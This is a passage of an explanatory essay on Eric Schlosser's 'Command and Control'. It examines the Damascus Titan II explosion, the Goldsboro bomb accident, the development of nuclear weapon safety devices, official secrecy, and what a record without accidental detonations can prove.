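# Eric Schlosser's Command and Control: nuclear near-misses and the illusion of safety

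## What does Command and Control argue, and what happened at Damascus?

*Command and Control* (2013) is a history of the American nuclear arsenal by Eric Schlosser, a journalist who made his name with *Fast Food Nation*. The book alternates between two stories. One is a detailed account of an explosion in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980, which killed an airman and threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The other begins with the first atomic test in 1945 and follows the effort to keep thousands of weapons ready for use at any moment without one of them going off by mistake.

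*Command and Control* is about the danger of an accidental nuclear explosion. No American weapon has ever caused one. Schlosser argues that this is due to luck as well as skill, and that officials claimed the weapons were far safer than they were.

*Command and Control* argues that nuclear weapon accidents were common and that the safeguards were weaker than officials claimed. The Pentagon acknowledges 32 "Broken Arrows", its term for serious nuclear weapon accidents such as a fire, an explosion, a jettisoned bomb or a radioactive release, while a declassified list of both minor and serious mishaps has about a thousand entries. Robert Kenner's documentary of the book (transcript, PBS Wisconsin, *Command and Control, Full Film*, 2017) interviews engineers from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. They had read the accident reports and realised that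 a fire could melt the solder on a circuit board and open an electrical path around a safety device. Bob Peurifoy, who directed weapon development at Sandia, could not "in good conscience" swear that the 20,000 to 25,000 weapons in the stockpile were adequately safe.

Secrecy made this worse. Peurifoy had no access to many of the accident records and first saw the long list when Schlosser showed it to him, well after the Cold War. This is the best-supported part of the thesis because it rests on the testimony of the person whose job was to reduce the danger.

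Readers remember Schlosser's point about luck, which he has been careful to qualify. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Drollette (2023) remarked that it was a wonder nobody had blown the country up. Schlosser credited first the engineers and physicists at the weapons laboratories, then the discipline of the armed services, and only then "sheer luck". He also said that today's weapons are far safer than their predecessors, though never perfectly safe.

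Schlosser spent about six years on the book. Boulder Weekly's *Eric Schlosser burrows into one of the U.S.'s biggest nuclear threats*, an admiring profile by one of the book's fact-checkers, describes boxes of declassified Air Force reports in which a few hundred pages might yield a handful of usable sentences. He combined these reports with long interviews with the men who had been at Damascus. The Los Angeles Times' *Eric Schlosser's 'Command and Control' probes the safety of nukes* (2013) praised the book as a techno-thriller, and it was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize for History.

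Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, reviewed *Command and Control* for *Physics Today* (Wellerstein, 2014). He had expected to dislike it, suspecting that journalists make poor historians, but called it the best book on nuclear weapons in several years. He found a few outright mistakes in the pages on the Manhattan Project and some doubtful interpretations, but judged that none of them significantly changed the narrative or the key findings. He also accepted the book's claim about secrecy, that the Air Force and the weapon engineers were not always looking at the same evidence.

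### How a nuclear weapon goes off

Each of these weapons has a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which cannot sustain a runaway chain reaction at its normal density. A shell of conventional high explosive, with detonators spaced over it, surrounds the core. If the detonators all fire at almost the same instant, the blast travels inward evenly and compresses the core until a runaway chain reaction begins. The first design had 32 detonators, which had to fire less than a microsecond apart. In a hydrogen bomb, this first explosion sets off a second, much larger stage.

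Electricity sets off a nuclear weapon's detonators. On a typical early bomb, release from the aircraft pulled out a set of arming wires. Timers, pressure switches and radar then tracked the fall, a high-voltage unit charged up, and a final signal sent the charge into the detonators. Schlosser told Drollette that keeping electricity away from the detonators is the bedrock of nuclear weapon safety. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, a single switch in this chain prevented a detonation.

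An accident can cause a nuclear explosion in two ways. Stray current can fire all the detonators together, as a deliberate order would. A fire or hard impact can also set off the explosive at one point, producing a lopsided blast that tends to scatter the core rather than compress it. Whether that blast produces any nuclear yield depends on the weapon's design. A weapon is one-point safe if setting off its explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. The American criterion allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. One-point safety does not protect against stray current that fires all the detonators.

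Early bombs had a cruder but better protection, because crews kept the core in a separate container until they needed it. According to Defense Department summaries in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), a bomb fell out of a B-36 near Albuquerque in May 1957, taking the bomb-bay doors with it. Its conventional explosive went off and dug a crater 25 feet across, but a nuclear explosion was impossible because the core was still on the aircraft.

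Sealed-pit weapons, which entered the arsenal in the late 1950s, have their nuclear core permanently inside. They need no assembly, which suited missiles and bombers that had to leave within minutes. But everything required for a nuclear explosion is always in one case, even during a crash.

Weapon designers call this trade-off the always/never dilemma. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it and must never explode otherwise, but a measure that serves one aim can harm the other. The clearest case is the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile. According to *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, The Nation's review of the book, the standard safety measure had a major defect in this warhead, so the designers added a special one. They put a wire of neutron-absorbing metal inside the core to stop a chain reaction, and a small motor was supposed to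 pull it out during arming. In storage the wire grew brittle and could jam or snap. A warhead with the wire stuck inside was extremely safe but was also a dud. The review adds that the military more often favoured "always" and resisted paying for safety devices it thought unnecessary.

### The Damascus accident

The Titan II was the largest intercontinental missile the United States ever built. It stood 103 feet tall and carried the W-53, the country's most powerful missile warhead. By 1980 it was old and prone to leaks. Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, says in the documentary that the United States kept it in service partly to trade away in arms talks with the Soviet Union. Each of the missile's two stages held a tank of oxidizer above a tank of fuel, and the two liquids ignite on contact. Launch Complex 374-7, a few miles north of Damascus, was one of 18 Titan sites in Arkansas.

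On 18 September a warning light showed low pressure in the upper oxidizer tank. The fix was to unscrew a cap and add nitrogen. David Powell, aged 21, and Jeffrey Plumb, a 19-year-old trainee, entered the silo at about 6:30 p.m., after about 11 and a half hours on duty. Powell had left the torque wrench in the truck. The Air Force had only recently made that wrench compulsory for the job, so he used a ratchet, as he had for three years. The socket would not lock onto the ratchet. It came off, bounced on the work platform, slipped through the gap beside the missile, hit the steel ring on which the missile stood and rebounded into the lower fuel tank, making a hole that sprayed fuel.

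Accounts differ on minor details, such as whether the socket weighed eight or nine pounds and whether it fell 70 or 80 feet. In the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Explosive era* (2015), the former Titan commander Ken Grunewald says that the tool was a wrench the team picked up in the silo, where it was serving as a doorstop. Grunewald was in Nebraska that night, so Powell's own account is the better evidence.

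For about half an hour the four-man launch crew did not know what had happened. Powell reported a milky white cloud but avoided the word "fuel" over the radio so as not to alarm the commander. Alarms in the control room showed pressure falling in one tank and the silo's water sprays running as if there were a fire, a combination that made no sense to the crew. They worked through their checklists for fuel and for oxidizer, but they had no checklist for a hole in the missile.

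As the lower fuel tank emptied, it would lose the pressure that kept it rigid and might collapse under the weight of the full oxidizer tank, the second stage and the warhead. If it did, the oxidizer would mix with the fuel and the missile would explode. Heat was also making the oxidizer expand, which could burst its tank.

Deciding how to respond was much harder. Colonel John Moser, who commanded the missile wing at Little Rock, had been in the post for three months and had never worked with the Titan before. He assembled specialists by telephone, including the manufacturer, but the Strategic Air Command in Omaha took over the decisions. Lieutenant General Lloyd Leavitt, who was in charge there, had no missile background that Moser knew of. Opening the silo door might have vented the fumes, but it might also have left a clear path for the warhead to be thrown out if the missile exploded.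 Keeping the crew underground would have preserved access to the gauges and controls but risked four lives. Two of the crew asked to stay, but the commanders chose to evacuate, and the control room was empty by about 9 p.m.

That decision left nobody inside to read the tank pressures or open the doors. Sergeant Jeff Kennedy, an experienced repairman, went down the escape hatch alone to look at the gauges, breaking the rule against entering certain areas without a partner. He came back convinced that there was still time to save the missile. Hours later, commanders in Omaha decided to send men in through the main entrance, where they had to break in with bolt cutters and a crowbar. Kennedy proposed using the escape hatch instead, but a superior overruled him.

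Greg Devlin and Rex Hukle went first and ran short of air. The vapour had already exceeded their meter's range. At that concentration it could damage their suits and almost any spark might ignite it, but Leavitt told the team to press on. Kennedy and Senior Airman David Livingston replaced them, got through a blast door, found the fumes too thick to see through and withdrew. An order then came to go back and switch on an exhaust fan, and Livingston went.

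The silo exploded at about 3 a.m. on 19 September, probably when the fan's electrics ignited the vapour. In the documentary, the explosion follows within seconds of Livingston's descent, but the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)* places both men back at the surface, sitting on the edge of the entrance. Both accounts could be true if Livingston had turned on the fan and climbed out again. Livingston, who was 22, died of his injuries that day, and 21 others were hurt.

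The official summary puts the interval from puncture to explosion at about eight and a half hours, which matches the clock times; the ten hours given in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette is too long. The blast threw the 740-ton silo door some 600 feet. Sources disagree about how far it threw the warhead. The Press' *N-warhead blown clear* (1980) cited unnamed sources for a figure of 30 metres, Grunewald said 200 feet, and both the Center for Defense Information and The Christian Science Monitor's *Warhead at USAF base after trip from blast site* gave 600 feet. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas puts it about 100 feet from the entry gate, and measuring from the gate rather than the silo may explain part of the disagreement. Early reports may also have confused the warhead with the door. The warhead came to rest in a ditch with a slight dent, and nobody detected a radioactive release.

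Through all this, the Air Force maintained its secrecy and refused to tell the county sheriff whether there was a warhead. According to Moser, Vice President Walter Mondale, who was in Arkansas that evening, asked an Air Force colonel the same question, and the colonel also refused to answer.

### A normal accident?

The Air Force blamed human error. It disciplined Powell for using the wrong tool and reprimanded Kennedy for going in alone, though it later gave him a medal for heroism. Forty years later, Knight (2020) still wrote in the Air Force history column *AMC Heritage* that the lesson was to stick to mandated guidance.

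Schlosser rejects this reading and calls Damascus a normal accident, a term the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. In a normal accident, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. The system's parts interact in complicated ways and are tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads quickly to the next. "Normal" means that the system's structure will produce such accidents sooner or later, however rare they are. Damascus fits this description in several ways. A trivial event started it, the leak in one tank endangered the tank above, and the people at the controls could not work out what was happening in the silo. Schlosser says in the documentary that if the system had worked properly, a dropped tool could not have sent a warhead into a field. The Nation adds that shortcuts like Powell's are an ordinary response to cumbersome rules,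 and that no organisation can count on everyone to follow procedure.

This explanation is more persuasive about the cause of the leak than about the explosion. The explosion came eight and a half hours after the leak began, which is a long time for a tightly coupled system, and the specialists understood early on that the missile might collapse. Poor decisions then caused much of the damage, especially the order to run an electric fan in a silo full of explosive vapour. Better decisions might have saved Livingston even if the missile was already lost.

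The Damascus accident is also a poor guide to how safe the warhead was. Hans Mark, the Air Force Secretary, said at the time that there had been no danger, because a warhead could detonate only after a carefully orchestrated series of events, which a fire was more likely to interrupt than complete. Grunewald agreed that the warhead was "never in danger of detonating". Peurifoy, who flew to the site fearing that the warhead might be armed, learned on arrival that the risk was "approximately zero", but for the narrower reason that the warhead had no source of power.

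If that is right, the explosion severely tested the warhead's casing and conventional explosive but barely tested its electrical safeguards, because there was no current for them to block. Nor did it show how the warhead would have behaved in a long fire while still attached to the missile and its electrical supply. The Sandia engineers had come to doubt general assurances about fire like Mark's, and Schlosser counts the W-53 among the warheads they considered vulnerable. Moser recalled that nobody on call that night knew anything about the warhead.

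## How close did American weapons come to exploding by accident?

The Damascus accident shows less about how well the electrical safeguards worked than accidents in which a weapon had power, was in a fire or went partway through its arming sequence. The published totals do not show how many accidents of this kind there were.

### What the counts measure

The Pentagon lists 32 Broken Arrows from 1950 to 1980. Schlosser obtained a longer list, a 225-page Defense Department document of October 1967, which has about 1,000 accidents and incidents from July 1957 to March 1967. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review of Schlosser's book, cites a document showing that at least 1,200 weapons were involved in incidents from 1950 through 1968. It makes no sense to add these figures or divide one by another, because the first two count events and the third counts weapons. A bomber crash with four bombs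 aboard would add one to a count of accidents and four to a count of weapons.

None of these figures is a count of near-misses. Schlosser concedes that 16 of the 32 Broken Arrows could not have produced a nuclear detonation, because the bombs were incomplete or had no core. But the official definition also leaves out serious events. Schlosser told Drollette that dropping a coreless bomb into the sea counts as a Broken Arrow, while a lightning strike on a Jupiter missile would not, even though the strike would be more likely to cause a nuclear explosion.

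The longer list, from 1967, probably includes errors that made an explosion less likely as well as errors that made one more likely. It seems likely to follow the official definitions reproduced in *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report by Sandia Corporation, which then ran the laboratory. An "accident" meant the loss of a weapon, serious damage to it, an explosion of any kind, radioactive contamination or a hazard to the public. An "incident" could be almost anything else that went wrong, including handling errors that might start the arming sequence and ones that might leave the bomb weaker or a dud. The early record is also patchy, because the armed services had no formal reporting procedure before 1958.

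The thousand entries therefore show how often something went wrong around a nuclear weapon, but only a fraction can have been near-misses. Schlosser would say only "a lot" when Drollette asked him for the real number of Broken Arrows.

### Goldsboro, safeguard by safeguard

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes through a hole in its right wing. It was carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. The pilot lost control while preparing to land near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up at roughly 9,000 feet. Three of the eight crew died, and both bombs fell out.

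Specialists from Sandia and Los Alamos reached the base that night. One of them, Bickelman (1961), in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, recorded the state of each bomb's components:

| Component | Bomb that came down by parachute | Bomb that fell free |
|---|---|---|
| Arming rods, which start a small generator | Out | Out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
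| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Ran 12 to 15 seconds, stopped on impact |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | Safe | Dial read "arm", but the contacts never closed |
| Valve for tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion | Shut | Shut |

Most of these parts were supposed to operate during a fall. Their purpose was to distinguish a bomb on its way to a target from one in storage, but a bomber that breaks up in the air also drops its bombs. Only two steps inside the bomb depended on a decision by the crew. They had to pull out the safing pins with a lanyard that ran to the cockpit and send a 28-volt signal to turn the arm/safe switch. As the aircraft twisted, it pulled the lanyards and removed the pins.

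The bomb with the parachute then went through its whole sequence. According to a 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie, quoted in Wellerstein's *The final switch* (2013), a crush switch sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground. The arm/safe switch was still at "safe" and blocked the signal. The bomb came to rest upright, with its nose 18 inches into the soil and its parachute in the trees.

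The other bomb hit the ground before its timer had run down. It looked more alarming because its arm/safe dial pointed to "arm", and the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) at first identified it as the closer call. The Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that obtains secret documents, corrected this after hearing from Schlosser. Bickelman had found that the impact wrecked the inside of the switch and turned the dial without closing the contacts. Brodie also writes in the review that this bomb's conventional explosive went off on impact. People at the site thought so too when they saw the crater, but Bickelman examined the recovered parts, which are better evidence, and concluded that it had not. The bomb's second stage, which contained highly enriched uranium, is still in the ground.

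### Did one switch prevent a disaster?

The claim comes from Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, who wrote in a 1969 memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe. Jones counted four safety mechanisms, three of which no longer offered any protection. This is a fair description of the bomb with the parachute. Bickelman credits the arm/safe switch with preventing the detonation, and a second Sandia report from the same month reaches the same conclusion. The National Security Archive (2022) published that second report after its fuller release in 2021.

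Some of the objections are mistaken. Wellerstein found readers insisting that the bomb had no core, probably because they were thinking of a different bomb, lost near Savannah in 1958. Some published accounts of Goldsboro repeat the error. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* corrects them, identifying the bombs as most likely sealed-pit Mark 39s, a version that entered the stockpile in 1957. Other readers argued that an accident could not fire all the detonators at once, but the danger at Goldsboro was that the bomb's own firing system would set them all off together.

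A better objection is that "one switch" may be a slight exaggeration. Many accounts, including a photo caption in Drollette's interview, name the T-249, a cockpit control, but the switch Bickelman credits was inside the bomb. He assumed that the T-249 and a second cockpit control were also at their safe settings, though investigators had recovered too little of either to check. Neither control would have helped if torn wiring had sent 28 volts directly to the bomb's switch. Bickelman's list also shows a high-voltage safing switch in the same bomb, again at "safe", but he does not explain whether it could have stopped the firing signal by itself.

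People also disagree about what the switch's success means. In a Sandia training film that Schlosser obtained, an engineer remarks that some would say the bomb worked exactly as designed, while others would say that all but one switch operated. Both descriptions are accurate. According to the film, this type of switch had operated inadvertently in "30-some" other incidents. Jones knew of bombs that had flown with the switch already set to "arm" because of a short circuit or human error. Nobody gives the number of flights without such a fault, so the 30 cases cannot be turned into a probability. They show that the fault was recurrent, and the same fault in this bomb that night would probably have caused a four-megaton explosion at ground level. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said in 1963 that "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion.

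### Fires and charged bombs

That same month, a few days before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, the pilot of an F-100D fighter on alert at Lakenheath in England started his engines and accidentally dropped the underwing fuel tanks. The tanks ruptured on the runway, the fuel caught fire, and flames engulfed the Mark 28 hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put out the flames before the bomb's conventional explosive could detonate. The American and British governments denied that the accident had happened, and it is not one of the 32 Broken Arrows. Schlosser learned of it through a Freedom of Information request. No one knows how close the bomb came to a nuclear explosion, but Sandia later placed this model among the four weapons whose safety it considered most urgent.

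In 1960, NATO fighters still carried the Mark 7, an atomic bomb from the Korean War years. Pulling out its arming wires started the arming sequence and could charge the unit that fired the detonators. According to a document Schlosser obtained, handlers unloaded a rocket-propelled version from a Navy aircraft in the spring of 1960 while this unit was fully charged. Harold Agnew, later the director of Los Alamos, told Schlosser he had watched a crew at a NATO base pull out the wires while unloading a Mark 7. A weapons designer described a similar scare in Florida.

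Schlosser said in the Drollette interview that some of the older weapons, once charged, could detonate if they fell six or seven feet. A nuclear explosion would also require the core to be in place, and he did not say whether it was. Crews normally kept the core separate from the weapon, but the Sandia Corporation pointed out in 1961 that they could not do this and keep a bomb ready for immediate take-off. These cases are better evidence of careless handling than of near-detonations.

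An accident could also remain dangerous after it seemed to be over. In December 1964 the warhead section of a Minuteman missile in South Dakota came loose and fell about 75 feet to the floor of the silo. According to a Sandia report on the accident, which the National Security Archive also published in 2022, the recovery could have caused a serious mishap if technicians had not isolated the warhead from static and other electricity.

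### How fire and crushing could defeat the safeguards

In 1961 Sandia still thought that fire or impact was fairly unlikely to arm a weapon, but that the risk was never negligible. Designers relied on physically separating sources of current from the circuits that fired the detonators. In the late 1960s Sandia set up a department to examine whether this separation was enough, and the engineer Stan Spray and his colleagues tested components under accident conditions.

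The results shocked even the safety engineers, Sandia engineer Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history and explanation of weapon safety. Wires on opposite sides of a warhead could end up touching. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and a blow or a stray signal could force a switch closed. The usual safety analysis estimated how likely each switch was to fail, so it could not account for circuits that the accident created.

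The answer was a design called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, the source of the strong link and the weak link. It has four parts:

- **Isolation.** A metal barrier surrounds the detonators and the parts that fire them, and keeps out stray electricity.
- **Incompatibility.** The arming signal has to pass through strong links, robust switches in openings in the barrier. A strong link accepts only a complex pattern of pulses that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A wrong pattern locks it in the safe position.
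- **Inoperability.** No barrier can survive every fire. A weak link is a part essential to detonation that fails permanently at a lower temperature than the barrier and the strong links, so the weapon is dead before its protection gives way.
- **Independence.** The weapon has more than one such safeguard, and no single fault should defeat them all.

The Goldsboro switch needed only 28 volts of direct current, which almost any crossed wire in the aircraft could supply. A strong link would instead have required a coded pattern that is not stored in the weapon and that the crew sends only when arming it. A 1990 congressional panel under the physicist Sidney Drell described the standard arrangement as two strong links, one that opens to the crew's code and one that responds to the motion of a proper flight. A bomb falling from a broken aircraft might satisfy the second link, as it satisfied the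 sensors at Goldsboro, but the coded link would still block the signal.

### Why adoption took so long

Sandia developed the design in 1972, and the first weapons to use it entered the stockpile in 1977, but as late as 1990 only half the stockpile had it. One reason was cost, because nearly every weapon of the 1970s needed some alteration. Weaver writes that both the weapons laboratories and the Defense Department were reluctant to pay for a general refit. They mostly waited for new weapons to replace old ones. Another reason was the always/never dilemma, since the armed services feared that an added switch might fail in war. Wounded pride also played some part. When Sandia engineers called an earlier safety device a "goofproofer", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

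In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the government that seven air-delivered weapon systems needed to be retired or modified. William Stevens, who led the work on the new design, recalled that the response was "mostly delaying actions". Sandia staff took a board of burned and crushed components to their briefings, which angered defence officials, who saw it as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

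According to the National Security Archive's summary of Brodie's review, senior officials justified the delay on the grounds that no weapon had ever exploded by accident. They decided they could carry on with more studies and gradual improvements rather than replace all the existing weapons, even though Sandia could not calculate how unsafe those weapons were. Sandia then named four weapons that needed attention on a "time urgent" basis: the Genie and Nike-Hercules air-defence weapons, the Mark 28, which was involved in the Lakenheath fire, and the B53, the bomb version of the Damascus warhead. The Defense Department accepted this in principle in 1979, but Brodie was still worried about all four in 1987.

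Publicity eventually brought about a change that the briefings had not. Senior officials had sidestepped questions about the warhead of the SRAM, a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. In 1990, after Senator John Glenn took an interest and the *Washington Post* exposed the problem, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney stopped alert bombers from carrying these missiles in peacetime.

### What secrecy hid, and from whom

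Stevens, like Peurifoy, had never seen the 1957 to 1967 list until Schlosser showed it to him. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes three decades spent on preventing nuclear weapon accidents, and Stevens had compiled Sandia's own summary of the accidents in 1986. Both men were greatly upset to find many events in the list that they had never heard of.

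Sandia's engineers had long lacked complete accident data. In a 1959 study, for which the armed services had been reluctant to provide data, Sandia asked the Defense Department to report every accident and incident to it. Two years later it was still asking for the data to be collected centrally, and its own table covered only accidents of which it had "official notification". Wellerstein (2014), in *Accidents and the bomb*, writes that the Air Force later stopped reporting some of its accidents to Sandia's engineers. He thinks this explains why official accounts contradict each other. The engineers knew how the weapons could fail but not how often they had been in accidents or incidents. Commanders had data showing that the weapons were safe but did not know how others had filtered it.

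This supports Schlosser's claim about secrecy, with one qualification. Sandia had people at Goldsboro within a day and a written report within weeks. Its engineers discovered the danger of fire through work in their own laboratory, without the list. Secrecy kept them from learning how often weapons were exposed to danger, which would have strengthened their case for spending money, but not from learning how a weapon might go off. The public knew much less. In 1966 the *New York Times* still quoted military assurances that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion was so remote as to be "ruled out completely".

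### False alarms are a different danger

*Command and Control* also describes false alarms, which people often lump together with weapon accidents. In November 1979 computers at the North American air defence headquarters sent out data from a training tape that showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Command centres across the country began taking precautions before anyone established that the attack was not real. No weapon was damaged, dropped or on fire, but leaders could have ordered a launch in response. A strong link offers no protection against a deliberate launch, because the crews would have sent the correct code.

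Bruce Blair, who had served in the Strategic Air Command's airborne command post, thought Schlosser deserved a medal. His review called the book "impressively accurate down to the smallest details", then listed 25 clarifications and corrections. On the 1979 alarm, Blair explained that someone had left the tape in an offline backup computer, which later came into use when the main computers needed maintenance. He also doubted that the emergency aircraft took off without the president, since an operator aboard said it only taxied. He noted that the highest-level conferences to assess a possible missile attack had met only a handful of times, whereas the book gives the impression that they met once or twice a week.

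Blair's most important doubt concerns January 1995, when Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket. In the familiar version, which Schlosser repeats, President Boris Yeltsin activated the case holding his launch codes and prepared to retaliate. Blair points out that Yeltsin was the main source for this version. A general on duty in Russia's missile forces told Blair that the alarm was over before anyone contacted Yeltsin, who then staged a re-enactment to look tough during the war in Chechnya. Blair does not name the general or insist that he was right. Each version depends on one witness with a stake in it, so the story is too uncertain to prove that the world nearly went to war that day.

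Nearly all of Blair's corrections concern launch orders, war plans and warning systems. He does not correct Schlosser's account of Goldsboro or of any other accident in which a weapon might have exploded.

### The arsenal after the Cold War

By the mid-1990s much of the old danger had gone. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, argued that every weapon the United States planned to keep was "fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion", though he accepted that a fire or explosion might still scatter plutonium. The older weapons without strong links were due to be retired. President George H. W. Bush had taken the bombers off alert in 1991, which mattered because aircraft had figured in 84 per cent of serious accidents. Mello, writing for a group critical of the weapons laboratories, believed that the laboratories were using safety as an excuse for new facilities and budgets.

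Much of his evidence is testimony from officials, and officials had given confident assurances before. But he could also cite a paper by Drell and Peurifoy, who had both pressed for safer weapons. They opposed changing the nuclear components of the remaining weapons because the United States could no longer test the result, and further testing might encourage other countries to build weapons of their own. Peurifoy's support matters a good deal because he refused to vouch for the Cold War stockpile. Weaver reports that experts at a 2012 workshop were not greatly worried about accidental detonation either.

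Schlosser agrees that today's weapons are far safer, but he considers a weapon entirely safe only while its core is stored somewhere else. Accidents around the weapons continue. In 2008 a maintenance crew at a Minuteman silo in Wyoming discovered that a fire had burned through cables leading to the missile. The fire had gone unnoticed for five days. The warhead was undamaged.

Schlosser goes too far when he tells Drollette that any probability above zero means an accidental detonation "will happen", whether tomorrow or in a million years. That follows only if such weapons remain in service indefinitely and the risk does not keep shrinking.

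## What does a record without an accidental explosion prove?

Senior officials put off refitting the stockpile partly because no weapon had ever exploded by accident. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, had rejected that reasoning years earlier. His *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and adding sensors to keep them from firing without authorisation. The Nation's review quotes his warning that "the past safety record means nothing for the future". According to the review, this was because designs and circumstances kept changing, and nobody could calculate the risk of every new situation.

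The timing of the memo supports him. Most of the record in 1958 came from bombs whose cores the crews kept separate. Years of accidents with those bombs showed nothing about how sealed-pit weapons, which were just arriving, would behave in a crash. As a general rule, though, "nothing" is too strong, because a clean record is evidence about similar weapons in similar conditions, but it is hard to find enough such cases.

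### Twenty-three fires

William Stevens faced this problem when he took charge of Sandia's new nuclear safety department in 1968. According to *Command and Control*, the accident reports showed that 23 weapons had been directly in a fire and none had detonated. That might mean that fire could not detonate a nuclear weapon, or that the next fire would do so.

The 23 fires without a nuclear explosion set only a loose upper limit on the risk. Suppose that the fires were comparable and independent, and that each had the same unknown chance, *p*, of causing a nuclear explosion. The chance of no explosion in all 23 is (1 − *p*)²³, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 12 per cent. The record therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, a risk above roughly one in eight per fire. The true risk may have been zero, but a risk of 3 per cent per fire would still have left about a 50 per cent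 chance of the same record.

Sandia had been promising that a weapon caught in a fire would have a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was no higher would take about three million fires without an explosion, because for small risks the number of trials needed is about three divided by the risk.

Even the 12 per cent ceiling depends on generous assumptions. Some of the 23 weapons may have had no core, and those should not count. If only 12 were complete, the ceiling rises to 22 per cent. Weapons that burn together, as four did at Thule in Greenland in 1968, also provide less information than four separate fires. And a brief fuel fire on a runway is weak evidence about what would happen in a long one inside a missile silo.

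In *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, an introduction to the modern safety design, Sandia engineer Wolfgang (2012) writes that a failure rate of one in a million is almost impossible to verify by testing, because the tests would consume tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than anyone would ever make for the weapons.

Sandia changed its view of fire because it learned how the parts behaved, which no number of uneventful fires would have revealed. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) described storage and handling accidents, including fires, as the easiest kind to design against. It relied on heat-sensitive fuses, which were supposed to melt and break the circuit before the weapon's batteries could activate. Schlosser relates that Stan Spray's tests at Sandia later showed that melted solder could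 flow back into place and reconnect the wires.

Stevens describes another case in his history of the work, which the National Security Archive (2022) obtained and published. A heavy current charred a circuit board from the W72, the warhead of the Walleye guided bomb, and created unintended connections. The factory had made only about five W72s by then, and their safety record was perfect. Sandia's managers still immediately urged the government to halt production and recall the warheads, and engineers added fuses to stop the current.

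Stevens concluded that safety should not depend on a probability. His staff had tried to count the ways a fairly simple electrical system could fail dangerously. To avoid secrecy rules, they used a circuit diagram for an imaginary electric stove, with switches like those of an early weapon, and called the project HOTPOINT. Sandia's fastest scientific computer found far too many failure paths for anyone to examine. Stevens wanted instead to put the safety devices on a table, state how each would behave in a fire and invite sceptics to prove him wrong. The strong link and weak link came out of this approach.

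### One in a million of what?

The promise of one in a million also had no units. Carl Walske, a physicist who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, raised the problem in 1967. A typical requirement of the time limited the probability of a nuclear explosion from a random component failure to one in a million during storage, transport and handling. It did not specify whether this limit applied to one weapon or a whole weapon system, or whether it covered a year, a lifetime or a single accident.

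Walske pointed out that if the one-in-a-million figure applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would carry a risk of about one in 100, which no one in authority could defend politically. Sandia's engineers replied that they had meant one in a million per accident.

The real stockpile was about 30,000 weapons, and the different readings give very different results for it:

- If each weapon has a one-in-a-million risk **per year**, the chance of at least one accidental detonation somewhere in the stockpile is about 3 per cent a year, or 26 per cent over a decade.
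- If the risk is **per lifetime** and a weapon serves for 20 years, the figure for the stockpile is about 0.15 per cent a year.
- If the risk is **per accident**, and about 130 weapons a year are in accidents or incidents, it is roughly one in 7,700 a year.

These sums assume that the weapons were equally risky and that their risks were independent. The 130 is the number of reports the armed services were filing each year by the 1960s, and counting one weapon per report is a simplification.

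Walske's standards, issued in March 1968, limited the probability of an accidental detonation in normal conditions to one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. In an abnormal environment, such as a crash or fire, the limit was one in a million for each accident or exposure. Stevens calculated that, for a stockpile of 10,000 warheads, the first standard reduced the risk in normal conditions from one in 100 to one in 100,000.

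These were requirements for new weapons, however, and did not show how safe the existing ones were. Walske wrote in his covering letter that he did not expect the requirements to add to the time or cost of developing a weapon. This suggests he thought the laboratories were already close to meeting them, but the tests at Sandia soon showed that they were not.

The accident record cannot show that the weapons met the accident standard, a one-in-a-million chance of detonation per weapon. If all 1,200 weapons in Sandia's count of significant incidents had met it, the chance of even a single detonation would have been only about one in 800. But 1,200 cases without a detonation rule out only a risk above one in 400 per weapon, which is 2,500 times the standard. Even that assumes the cases were comparable, and Schlosser's examples from the reports include both a warhead that fell four feet from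 a truck and a transport aircraft that was struck by lightning while carrying nine warheads.

The official figures also left out much of the danger. Walske's standards covered malfunctions of the weapon's components. The 1957 military study had already warned that such figures gave an unrealistic picture of safety because they usually excluded human error. Its author estimated that human error was about ten times as likely as a random component failure to cause a detonation, but admitted that this was little more than an educated guess. Weapons contractors nevertheless later produced estimates as low as one in 100 billion. Stevens dismissed these because no accident data could support them.

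### The risk the Army would accept

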